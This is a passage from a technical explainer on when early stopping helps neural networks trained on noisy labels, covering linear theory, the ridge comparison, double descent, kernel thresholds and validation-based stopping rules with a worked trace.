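Late fitting is also not always harmful. Here the noise in the weak directions barely raises the test error, so stopping at $t = 5$ would gain almost nothing.

### The best stopping time for each direction

How long the model should train depends on how much real signal a direction contains. Let $s$ be the signal, the square of the true weight along the direction. Let $v$ be the noise variance, which measures how far label noise typically moves the best-fitting weight $\hat{w}$ from the true one. At time $t$, the expected squared error of the model's weight is

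$$e^{-2\lambda t}\, s + (1 - e^{-\lambda t})^2\, v.$$

The first term is signal the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks with training. The second is noise it has already fitted, and it grows. Write $q$ for $e^{-\lambda t}$, the fraction still unfitted. The error is then $q^2 s + (1-q)^2 v$, and its slope is zero when $qs = (1-q)v$, or $q = v/(s+v)$. Solving for $t$ gives the best stopping time for that direction:

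$$t^* = \frac{\ln(1 + s/v)}{\lambda}.$$

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives an equivalent formula by finding when gradient descent has shrunk a direction by the ideal amount. The best stopping time increases with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only logarithmically. With $\lambda = 1$, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 increases the best time from 2.4 to 4.6.

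All directions in a model train for the same length of time. Suppose a model has the three directions below. The noise variance is 100 times larger in the weak directions because the inputs vary so little there that fitting the same label noise takes much larger weights.

| Direction | $\lambda$ | Signal $s$ | Noise $v$ | Best time | Error at its own best time | Error at $t = 92$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
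| Shared pattern | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rare but real pattern | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pure noise | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | | | 0.76 | 1.21 |

Stopping each direction at its own best time would give a total error of 0.76. The best single stopping time, about 92, gives 1.21. Stopping at 4.6, which suits the shared pattern, gives 2.75 because the model misses nearly all of the rare pattern, and training to the end gives 2.01. No stopping time can separate the rare pattern from the pure noise because they have the same eigenvalue and the model fits them at the same speed, which is the linear version of the difficulty in telling the hairless cat from a mislabelled one.

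Using a single stopping time for all directions adds less error when every direction contains some signal. Advani and Saxe studied a linear model with random inputs and equally strong signal, on average, in all directions. With the best single stopping time, the model's error was within about 3% of the lowest that any method could achieve under their assumptions.

### Why early stopping resembles a ridge penalty

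In that model, ridge regression achieves the lowest error. It solves directly for the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty of $\kappa$ times the sum of the squared weights. It fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$ of each direction, where $\lambda$ is the direction's eigenvalue. Like early stopping, it shrinks the weights most along directions with small eigenvalues.

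If the penalty is $\kappa = 1/t$, ridge and early stopping fit similar fractions of each direction. At $t = 5$, where the matching penalty is 0.2, ridge fits 4.8% of a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ and early stopping fits 4.9%. For a direction with $\lambda = 1$, ridge fits 83.3% and early stopping fits 99.3%. Early stopping always fits at least as much as ridge, and at most about 1.3 times as much.

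Ali and colleagues used this to compare expected squared errors in the weights. When ridge uses a penalty of $1/t$, the error of gradient flow at every time $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any features and true weights. When each method uses its best setting and the true weights have no preferred direction, the average error of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. The difference is typically smaller, and in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, their lowest errors differed by 0.4%.

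The match is only approximate, because no single penalty reproduces a stopped model. To fit the same fraction in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, ridge would need the penalty

$$\kappa(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda t} - 1}.$$

At $t = 5$ this is 0.195 for the noise direction and 0.007 for the shared pattern, about 29 times less. Early stopping therefore limits the noise but barely changes the shared pattern, while ridge shrinks both.

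For prediction error on new examples, Ali and colleagues proved the factor of 1.69 only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. They do not know whether it holds for every set of weights. Their results also cover only squared error, not cross-entropy.

Ridge can keep its small advantage over early stopping in classification. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a kernel method, which predicts from fixed similarities between examples, on data with some random labels. Whenever early stopping beat full training, a well-chosen ridge penalty did better still, though the differences were small.

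### A guarantee for networks with clustered data

A similar calculation applies to networks, even though their features are not fixed, as long as their parameters stay near their starting values. The Jacobian is a table with a row for every training example and a column for every parameter. Each entry is how much that example's prediction would change if that parameter moved slightly. If many examples have nearly the same row, a small change to the parameters moves all their predictions together, and the network quickly learns what they have in common.

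Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume the following:

- The inputs form $K$ tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all members of a cluster have the same true label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and different classes are at least $\delta$ apart.
- At most a share $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster is wrong, with $\rho \le \delta/8$.
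- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and a single output. Gradient descent on squared error trains the hidden weights, while the output weights stay fixed.
- The number of hidden units exceeds a bound that typically lies between $K^2$ and $K^4$ and does not depend on the number of training examples.

Under these conditions, there is a stopping time at which the network almost certainly predicts the *true* label of every input in every cluster, including the mislabelled training examples. Training reaches it in at most order $K$ steps, apart from factors that depend on how easily the network can tell the clusters apart.

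The proof splits the gap between the given labels and the predictions into two parts, the label errors and the gap between the true labels and the predictions. True labels are the same throughout a cluster, so the gap between them and the predictions lies almost entirely in the few directions that whole clusters share. Fitting the label errors means giving nearly identical inputs different outputs, which uses directions in which the network learns slowly. In its first steps, the network therefore learns something close to the average label of each cluster. If 10% of a "+1" cluster carries the label −1, the average is 0.8, which is still much closer to +1 than to −1.

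Li and colleagues also proved that memorising a wrong label moves the network's weights far from their starting point. Suppose two inputs are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and their labels differ by $\delta$. To fit both, the weights must move a distance of order $\delta/\varepsilon$, because the network has to magnify a tiny difference between the inputs into a large one between the outputs. The network stopped at the right time, by contrast, stays within about $\sqrt{K}$ of its start, again apart from factors for how distinct the clusters are.

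With two classes at −1 and +1, the theorem allows up to 25% of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. The limit falls to 12.5% with three evenly spaced classes, as in the running example of cats, chickens and dogs, and to 2.8% with ten. The running example has 5% wrong labels overall, which would satisfy the limit for three classes if the errors were spread evenly. But the theorem doesn't cover the hairless cat, because it requires clusters of similar size. If the hairless cat formed a cluster of one, mislabelling it would make 100% of that cluster's labels wrong, which is above the limit.

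In experiments, the effect held well beyond these limits. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST after giving up to half the training images random labels. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the original label for close to 100% of the training images. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its test accuracy had dropped. The effect was weaker on more varied data.

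They also checked the assumption about shared directions, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars and a network with about 270,000 parameters. Before and after training, only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values (which measure how strongly each direction affects the predictions) exceeded a tenth of the largest.

### When the features change during training

The theorem applies to a network whose parameters stay close to their initial values, so its features barely change, whereas practical networks usually do change their features. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small convolutional network that learns its features, with two classes and logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). Each input has one patch containing a fixed signal whose sign gives the true class, and another containing random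 noise that helps only to identify the example.

They proved that training passes through two stages. At the end of the first, the network predicts the true class for every example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second, the training loss approaches zero, and the network uses the noise patches of a constant fraction of the examples to memorise their wrong labels.

Logistic loss helps to explain the change, because each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to the probability the network gives to the class that contradicts its label. Suppose a two-class network trains on 950 correctly labelled examples and 50 mislabelled ones, and gives every example's true class a probability of 95%. Each correctly labelled example then pulls with a strength of 0.05, and each mislabelled one with a strength of 0.95. The two groups pull on the shared signal in opposite directions with equal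 total strength (950 × 0.05 = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5), so the signal stops growing. But each mislabelled example also pulls along its own noise patch, 19 times as hard as a correctly labelled one does and with little to oppose it.

If each class has 10% of its labels flipped, the theorem gives a test error of at least 5% at the end of the second stage. This error is partly due to how Han and colleagues construct the test inputs. Each input includes a noise patch taken from the training set plus some fresh noise, to imitate misleading features that recur in practice, so a memorised patch can directly cause a wrong prediction. The theorem also assumes that inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, and that signal strength and training set size are in a particular balance. It proves that the two stages can happen in a network that learns features, but not that they must happen in one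 trained on photographs.

### Network size and signal strength

A larger network can memorise more, so one might expect it to need early stopping more. The linear theory gives a different answer. In the published version of their paper, under the same title, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) consider a "teacher" that labels random inputs using random weights plus noise, and a "student" that learns from those labels. Both are linear. If the student has $N$ weights and $P$ training examples, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between

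$$\left(\sqrt{P/N} - 1\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\sqrt{P/N} + 1\right)^2.$$

After full training, the noise in a direction contributes an error proportional to $1/\lambda$, so very small eigenvalues do the most damage.

| Examples per weight, $P/N$ | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Largest possible magnification of noise, $1/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |
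| 1/2 | 0.09 | 11.7 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

Training too long is therefore most harmful when the numbers of weights and examples are about equal. Adding weights beyond that point reduces the damage. The additional directions have eigenvalues of zero because no training example varies along them, so gradient descent never changes the weights there. Any error from large starting weights in these directions is therefore permanent. When the network is much larger than the dataset, starting with small weights is as important as stopping early.

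Advani and Saxe's preprint includes simulations of nonlinear student networks trained on 300 examples. A teacher network with 30 hidden units labelled the examples, with noise as strong as the signal. Only the student's output layer was trainable. When training stopped at the ideal time, the largest student, with 16,326 hidden units, had the lowest test error. After very long training, the best size was about 60 hidden units. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the largest students gained almost nothing from stopping early. The harm from overtraining also peaked at intermediate sizes when both layers were trainable.

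The preprint reports similar trends for networks that learned to distinguish 1,024 handwritten sevens and nines, but those runs lasted only 5,000 epochs, which was too short to show overtraining clearly. The exact formulas apply to training with squared error on random inputs that have no clusters or rare groups. They predict how network size and noise affect the benefit of early stopping, but they don't give a stopping epoch for a real image classifier.

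### Separate time scales in two-layer networks

In a linear model, the gap between learning and memorising comes from the data's eigenvalues. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found another source of delay in networks that train both layers. Their inputs are random, and the label is a function of a single hidden direction in the input plus noise. The network has $m$ hidden units and small starting weights in its second layer. As $m$ grows, training separates into three periods:

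1. At times that do not grow with $m$, the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. At later times that are still much shorter than $m$, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant.
3. At times of order $m$ or more, the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero and test error rises.

The network fits noise later because its second-layer weights must first grow by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$, and gradient descent increases them slowly. As they grow, the first layer loses its alignment with the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this loss feature unlearning. By the end of training, the network predicts about as well as a method that never learned any features. A network that starts with large second-layer weights skips some or all of the early period of useful learning and generalises worse.

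By this account, a network twice as wide, trained on twice as much data, begins to overfit about twice as late. Because the comparison keeps the ratio of data to parameters fixed, it does not show that widening a network alone would postpone overfitting on a set of 1,000 photographs.

Most of the analysis relies on a method from statistical physics that replaces the network's prediction errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with its predictions. Montanari and Urbani rigorously proved only a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times much shorter than $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. For 10,000 hidden units, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, whereas overfitting is predicted to begin at a time of order 10,000. Their theory covers squared error and two-layer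 networks, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw almost no late rise in test error in some larger, deeper image networks.

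## Deciding whether early stopping will help

Networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise individual labels, which makes early stopping possible. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much the later memorisation raises test error. In some experiments the rise is several percentage points, and in others there is hardly any. Test error can also rise for a while and then fall below its earlier minimum, in which case stopping at the first rise gives a worse model than training for longer.

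### Gains on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10

For two ImageNet runs with true labels and no data augmentation, Zhang and colleagues reported the final test accuracy and the best test accuracy reached during training.

| Regularisation | Final accuracy | Best during training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.80% | 63.16% | 3.36 points |
| Weight decay | 67.18% | 72.57% | 5.39 points |

They call this only a potential gain because they chose the best stopping point using the same images on which they measured accuracy. But with 50,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so luck in that choice can explain only a small part of the difference.

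Augmentation improved accuracy about as much as early stopping did. A run with augmentation but no weight decay or dropout ended at 72.95% accuracy, slightly above the highest accuracy reached during the run with weight decay. Adding weight decay and dropout raised the final accuracy to 77.84%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the best accuracy during the augmented runs, so it is unclear whether early stopping would have improved those too.

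On CIFAR-10 they saw no potential benefit from stopping early, although the networks fitted essentially all the training labels. They did not explain why the results differed between the datasets. One plausible reason is that CIFAR-10 has few wrong or ambiguous labels, so there is little noise to memorise.

### Test error that falls twice

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Nakkiran and colleagues reported this pattern in large networks trained on noisy labels. They conjectured that longer training lets a network fit more examples, and that test error peaks when the network can only just fit the whole training set.

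Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, give a different explanation. Parts of a model learn at different speeds, and each has its own U-shaped error curve. If these curves reach their minima at different times, the total error can fall twice.

They proved this for linear regression with many more examples than features. Apart from a small correction and the unavoidable noise in new labels, the expected squared error is a sum with one term per feature, each of the same form as the error along a single direction in the previous section:

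$$U_i(t) = s_i\, q_i^2 + v\,(1 - q_i)^2, \qquad q_i = (1 - \eta_i \lambda_i)^t.$$

As before, $s_i$ is the signal, $v$ is the noise and $q_i$ is the fraction still unfitted, but $s_i$ and $v$ now measure error in the predictions, not in the weights. $q_i$ shrinks faster when the feature's variance $\lambda_i$ or its step size $\eta_i$ is larger.

An invented model has two features and learns one 100 times faster than the other. Both features have $v = 1$, and the fast feature has signal $s = 1$. The table gives the total error when the slow feature is strong and when it is weak. Time is scaled so that the unfitted fraction of the fast feature is $e^{-t}$.

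| Training time | Error from the fast feature | Total if the slow signal is 3 | Total if the slow signal is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.46 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 3.70 | 1.53 |
| 47 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| 139 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both total-error curves have a first minimum at a time of about 0.7, when the model has learned half of the fast feature. If the slow feature is strong, stopping there leaves an error of 3.46, almost twice the 1.75 reached at the second minimum. If it is weak, stopping at the first minimum is better. In both cases the error rises again after the second minimum, so training indefinitely is not the best choice.

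Using a separate step size for each feature can make the two minima coincide. The lowest total is then 1.25 with the strong slow feature and 0.88 with the weak one, both lower than any stopping time can achieve with a shared step size.

For two-layer networks, Heckel and Yilmaz proved only an upper bound with similar U-shaped parts, and only for extremely wide networks. Their experiments are better evidence that the explanation also applies to neural networks. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, and its last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. Giving the last layer a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best error achievable with early stopping. In ResNet-18, a standard residual network, using smaller steps in the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

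### How much label noise makes the first valley better

A rule that stops training after a few epochs without improvement will usually find only the first local minimum of the validation error. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured when stopping there is a mistake. They trained ResNet-18 at four widths on CIFAR-10, with between 0% and 10% random label noise, and averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise level.

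- With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every width.
- Below 2.5% noise, they saw no double descent.
- From 2.5% to 5% noise, the standard-width network had its lowest error at the end of training. For a network about 1.4 times as wide, this range extended to 7.5%.
- At 10% noise, both of these networks still showed double descent, but the first valley was lower than the second.
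- The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

Stopping at the first valley therefore reduced accuracy only when label noise was moderate. The photograph network, with 5% wrong labels, would be in that range if the same limits applied. But those limits come from one architecture trained on 50,000 images and may be quite different with 1,000 images. In the running example, validation error rises from 8% at epoch 20 to 11% at epoch 100, which is not enough to tell whether it would fall again by epoch 1,000.

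Stephenson and Lee explain the pattern with a linear model in which label noise affects only the directions that the model learns quickly. The slow directions are clean and informative, so error falls again when the model learns them. They chose this assumption because it produces double descent, so the model offers a possible explanation but isn't evidence that the explanation is correct.

They did test one consequence of it by reducing the training images to their 100 largest principal components, which keep 90% of the variation between images but lose fine detail. Double descent disappeared and test error rose, as one would expect if the fine detail was useful and slow to learn.

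Their other intervention is more practical. They took the network at various points in training and replaced its last-layer weights with an estimate of what those weights would become if that layer alone were trained to convergence. They calculated the estimate with a direct formula from the network's current features and the noisy training labels. This removed double descent at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and gave a lower test error than ordinary training whenever there was noise. Someone with saved checkpoints could try this without clean training labels, but would still need reliable validation labels to check that it worked.

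*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also finds that the last layer makes poor use of the features. In a network with double descent, a linear classifier applied to the network's features predicted the clean labels better than the network did. The features also deteriorated while test accuracy was falling, so a better last layer would not have recovered all the lost accuracy. When the researchers removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared.

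The second descent can take a very long time. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels to wrong ones. The test loss of a seven-layer network rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 and then fell. The loss of a five-layer network did not rise, and that of a three-layer network rose and had not recovered after a million epochs. The learning rate was very low, so these epoch counts are a poor guide to other training runs. The deeper networks also had more units, so depth may not be the only cause of these differences.

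Kubo and colleagues suggest that the seven-layer network recovers by handling mislabelled images separately. In its later layers, correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class produced increasingly different average activations. Activations for new images resembled those of the correctly labelled group when the network classified the images correctly, and those of the mislabelled group when it didn't. But the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well without a second descent, so separation is not enough to cause one.

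### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly long before it does well on new data. Power and colleagues described it in transformers trained on small mathematical tasks with no wrong labels. An ordinary stopping rule would have ended such a run while the model still did poorly on new data.

The delay can also occur without a transformer or clean labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová produced a similar delay in a kernel method by starting from large random weights. Some of the training labels were random, and the method fitted them before it had finished improving on new data. In another of their settings, test error fell late in training and then rose substantially. Stopping before the rise helped, but a rule that waited only briefly for improvement would have stopped training much too early.

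Grokking is worth considering when training accuracy is near 100%, validation accuracy is near chance, and there is good reason to think the task has an exact rule. The photograph network already classifies 92% of new images correctly at epoch 20, so the possibility of grokking is not a reason to train it for longer.

### Large image networks that did not need stopping

The strongest evidence against routine early stopping comes from an experiment by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 2,800 CIFAR-10 images of each, and added 1,400 images of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. A network could fit the car labels only by memorising them. During training, they tracked the error on 2,000 new cat and dog images and the share of training cars whose random labels the network had not yet fitted.

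They compared two-, four- and six-layer convolutional networks, two deeper residual networks, and a convolutional network with fixed random features and a trainable last layer. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 or 100 trainable parameters per training image. They trained all the networks with squared error, without augmentation or weight decay, and ran those with trainable features for 1,500 epochs.

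In the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as they memorised the cars, as the classical picture predicts. The larger, deeper networks reached their best test error only after they had fitted every random car label, and further training did little harm. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random.

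Cars look different from cats and dogs, so a network could memorise them in a part of its input space that new cats and dogs never reach. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. With squared error, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes again had their lowest average error after memorising all the random labels. Their error rose less afterwards than that of the two-layer and fixed-feature networks, but the rise was still visible in some architectures.

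They also tried a more typical training recipe, with cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that fell over time. All five architectures fitted the random labels and then stayed close to their best test error, whether the random labels were on cars or cats and dogs. For one residual network, they varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of random labels from 0% to 80%. The final accuracy varied widely, but the test error never rose substantially late in training.

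These results seem to conflict with some earlier ones. Stephenson and Lee's ResNet-18 did better at the first valley with 10% noise, and the residual networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained to separate animals from vehicles did better when stopped early. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 200 for every CIFAR-10 training image. The experiments also differ in the number of classes, the amount of data and the training settings, and nobody has established which of these matters. The hypothesis is therefore a good reason to test whether stopping helps, but the evidence is still too mixed to assume that it won't.

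### When a kernel method should train to the end

To show that memorising random labels need not raise test error at all, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods mathematically. Their inputs are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule with two classes. The similarity between two inputs is

$$k(x, x') = g\!\left(\frac{x \cdot x'}{d}\right)$$

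for some smooth function $g$. In many dimensions, two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $x \cdot x'/d$ is close to 0. Only the value and slope of $g$ at 0 then affect the comparison. When an input is compared with itself, $x \cdot x/d$ is 1. Two quantities follow from this:

$$\mu_1^2 = g'(0), \qquad \mu_*^2 = g(1) - g(0) - g'(0).$$

The first measures how strongly different examples share information, which is how the method learns the rule. The second is the extra similarity that each example has only with itself. It lets the method fit an example's label with almost no direct effect on predictions for other inputs, much as the weak features do in benign overfitting. The kernel angle compares the two:

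$$\gamma = \arctan\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_*}.$$

A large angle means that the shared part dominates. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that the need for early stopping depends on whether $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma_c$, which one can write as

$$\sin \gamma_c = (1 - \varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

With 10% random labels, the right-hand side is 0.718 and the threshold is about $0.255\pi$, or 46 degrees. With 20%, it is 0.638 and the threshold is about $0.220\pi$, or 40 degrees. (Half of the random labels happen to be correct when there are two classes, so these cases have about 5% and 10% wrong labels.) There are three regimes:

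- If $\gamma$ is above $\gamma_c$, test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps.
- If $\gamma$ is below $\gamma_c$, test error falls until the method has fitted every label exactly, but it ends higher than it would with the best kernel.
- If $\gamma$ equals $\gamma_c$, test error also falls to the end, and it finishes lower than any kernel of this type can reach at any stopping time.

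The threshold has a simple interpretation in terms of ridge regression. After full training, the method has learned a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + b)$ of the rule along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, where $b = \mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$. Ridge regression with a penalty of $b$ would learn the same fraction. Each example's extra similarity with itself therefore acts on new predictions like a built-in ridge penalty, even though the method fits every training label exactly. The ideal penalty is

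$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1,$$

which is 0.94 for 10% random labels and 1.45 for 20%. If the built-in penalty is smaller than this, early stopping supplies some of the missing regularisation. If it is larger, the method is already too heavily regularised, and stopping early would make that worse.

For example, with the Gaussian kernel $g(r) = e^{-\eta(1-r)}$, a larger $\eta$ makes similarity fall faster with distance, and the built-in penalty is $(e^\eta - 1 - \eta)/\eta$.

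| $\eta$ | Built-in penalty $b$ | Kernel angle | With 10% random labels | With 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | $0.276\pi$ | Stop early | Stop early |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | $0.228\pi$ | Train to the end | Stop early |
| 2 | 2.19 | $0.189\pi$ | Train to the end | Train to the end |

The threshold does not depend on the number of training examples per dimension or the size of the starting weights, but both affect how much is lost by missing the best stopping time. For a kernel angle of $0.2\pi$ and starting weights of zero, early stopping helps only when more than 26.3% of the labels are random, and even then the gains that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. The loss can be larger, as in their example where large starting weights delayed learning and test error later rose substantially.

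The proof covers squared error in the limit of many examples and dimensions. The threshold stays the same if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the rule favours none of those directions. Real image classes may well break that condition. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová applied Gaussian kernels to 3,072 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, early stopping helped with some kernels but not others, as the theory suggests. However, the theory assumes that the similarities between inputs are fixed, whereas networks learn their features. The theory shows that training to the end can be best despite random labels, but it does not explain why large networks often behave that way.

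### Shallow networks that do need stopping

Theories of networks that learn their features have so far reached the opposite conclusion. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that a two-layer convolutional network first learns the true pattern and later memorises wrong labels. If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is at most

$$e^{-d/(C n)},$$

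where $d$ is the dimension of each input patch, $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. The theorem requires $d$ to be larger than order $n^2$, so this error is tiny. After full training, by contrast, the error stays above a level set by the share of flipped labels. Without label noise, the same network can train to the end and still have a very low test error, so in this setting the wrong labels are what make stopping necessary. Montanari and Urbani's analysis of two-layer networks also favours stopping before the network fits the noise.

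These theorems are compatible with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, in which the two-layer networks also got worse late in training. The convolutional theorem may overstate the harm when test inputs contain entirely new noise, because the test inputs in the theorem reuse noise from the training set.

Han and colleagues, who proved the theorem, also trained a deeper network, VGG, to distinguish aeroplanes from cars after flipping 20% of the labels. It first predicted the true classes of the mislabelled images and later fitted their wrong labels. A tool that marks the pixels behind each prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but background noise at epochs 81 and 121. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, but this gap measures all the accuracy lost to label noise, not the part that early stopping would have saved. Han and colleagues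 leave open whether the two stages also occur in deeper networks with residual connections and normalisation, which are common in the networks that did not need early stopping.

### What to expect under different conditions

The most direct way to decide is to run one training job well past the first rise in validation error, save checkpoints, and compare the best with the last. A gain of half a percentage point would be hard to detect, because it is only two or three of the 500 validation photographs in the running example and could easily be chance. A gain of three points, like the one between epochs 20 and 100, is about 15 photographs and easier to detect.

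Whether early stopping helps also depends on how performance is measured. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report classification error on test data, which does not show whether the network's probabilities became overconfident. Someone who needs good probabilities may still want to stop training a network whose error has levelled off.

"Proved" in the table means proved for the simplified model named, not for practical networks in general.

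| Condition | What it suggests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and distinct classes | Little or nothing to gain from stopping | Observed on CIFAR-10; proved for a two-layer convolutional network |
| Moderate noise, about 2.5% to 5% | Stopping at the first valley may lose accuracy | Observed in ResNet-18 by Stephenson and Lee |
| Noise of 10% or more | The first valley may be the better one, but large networks differ | Observed, with conflicting results |
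| Shallow network or fixed features, with noisy labels | Stopping often helps | Observed; proved for some two-layer networks and kernels |
| Large, deep image network | Stopping may gain almost nothing, even with many random labels | Observed by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová; conjectured as a general rule |
| About as many parameters as examples | Training too long does the most damage | Proved for linear models by Advani and Saxe |
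| More or less training data | The size of the gain may change, but not whether there is one | Proved for kernels; observed in one residual network for 1,536 to 9,216 images |
| Data augmentation | Less to gain from stopping | Observed in deep networks on cats and dogs; conjectured for ImageNet |
| Test loss matters more than test error | The best stopping point may come earlier | Observed |
| Perfect training accuracy, chance-level validation accuracy and an exact rule to learn | Train for longer | Observed on small mathematical tasks |

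## Setting a stopping rule with a validation set

A stopping rule determines when to end training and which checkpoint to keep. Choosing the checkpoint is usually easy, because almost every rule keeps the one with the best validation score so far. Deciding how long to wait for a better score is harder, because validation curves fluctuate, and in double descent they can recover long after a rule with a short waiting period would have stopped training.

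### The procedure

1. Split the labelled data into training, validation and test sets before training begins. The owner of the photographs has 1,000, 500 and 500, the same proportions that Prechelt used. All pictures of the same animal should go into the same set.
2. Choose what to measure on the validation set and how often. A common choice is the loss after every epoch, though loss and accuracy can favour different checkpoints. On large datasets it is better to check every fixed number of training steps. Google's online guide to tuning deep networks advises against checking at fixed time intervals, because delays and interruptions make the resulting curve hard to interpret.
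3. Save a checkpoint whenever the score is the best so far. This takes only one spare copy of the parameters. NVIDIA's *Best Checkpoint Saving* also describes keeping regular checkpoints, which let someone resume from any epoch or study the run afterwards.
4. Apply the stopping rule, with a maximum run length in case it never triggers.
5. Restore the best checkpoint. When a rule ends training, the current network is by design several checks past its best.
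6. Measure the error on the test set once. If the owner dislikes the result, changes the rule and tests again, the test set has become a second validation set. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, calling data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased.

### Four kinds of rule

Most people now use patience. Let $L_t$ be the validation loss at check $t$ and $p$ the patience. Training stops at the first check where

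$$\min(L_{t-p+1}, \dots, L_t) \ge L_{t-p}.$$

In words, none of the last $p$ checks has improved on the one just before them. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which a tie does not count as an improvement. Patience is measured in checks, so a patience of 3 means waiting 3 epochs if there is a check every epoch and 15 if there is one every five.

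Prechelt defined three other families in the 1990s. The first uses the generalisation loss, which is how far the validation error $E_{va}(t)$ has risen above its lowest value so far, $E_{opt}(t)$, in per cent:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops training as soon as the validation error is more than $\alpha$ per cent above its lowest value so far. Unlike a patience rule, it does not depend on how long ago that lowest value occurred.

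The second family waits longer if the training error is still falling quickly, on the theory that the network may yet make up the lost ground. It measures progress over a strip of $k$ epochs, in parts per thousand:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\text{average training error in the strip}}{\text{lowest training error in the strip}} - 1\right).$$

The rule $PQ_\alpha$ stops training when the progress quotient $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose the generalisation loss is 6.5%. If the training errors in the last strip were 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34, progress is 76 and the quotient is 0.09, so training continues. If they were 0.102, 0.101, 0.101, 0.100 and 0.100, progress is 8 and the quotient is 0.81, so $PQ_{0.5}$ would stop but $PQ_1$ would not.

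The third family, $UP_s$, stops when the validation error has increased in $s$ successive strips, however small the increases. It resembles a patience rule but compares each check with the previous one instead of the best so far. If the loss reached a best of 0.46 and then alternated between 0.49 and 0.48, a patience rule would eventually stop training, but $UP_2$ never would. Prechelt therefore also stopped training in all three families when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

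### A worked trace

Suppose a network has the following validation losses over eight epochs, with a check after each one.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Best so far | Checks since the best | Generalisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1 | 2.1% |
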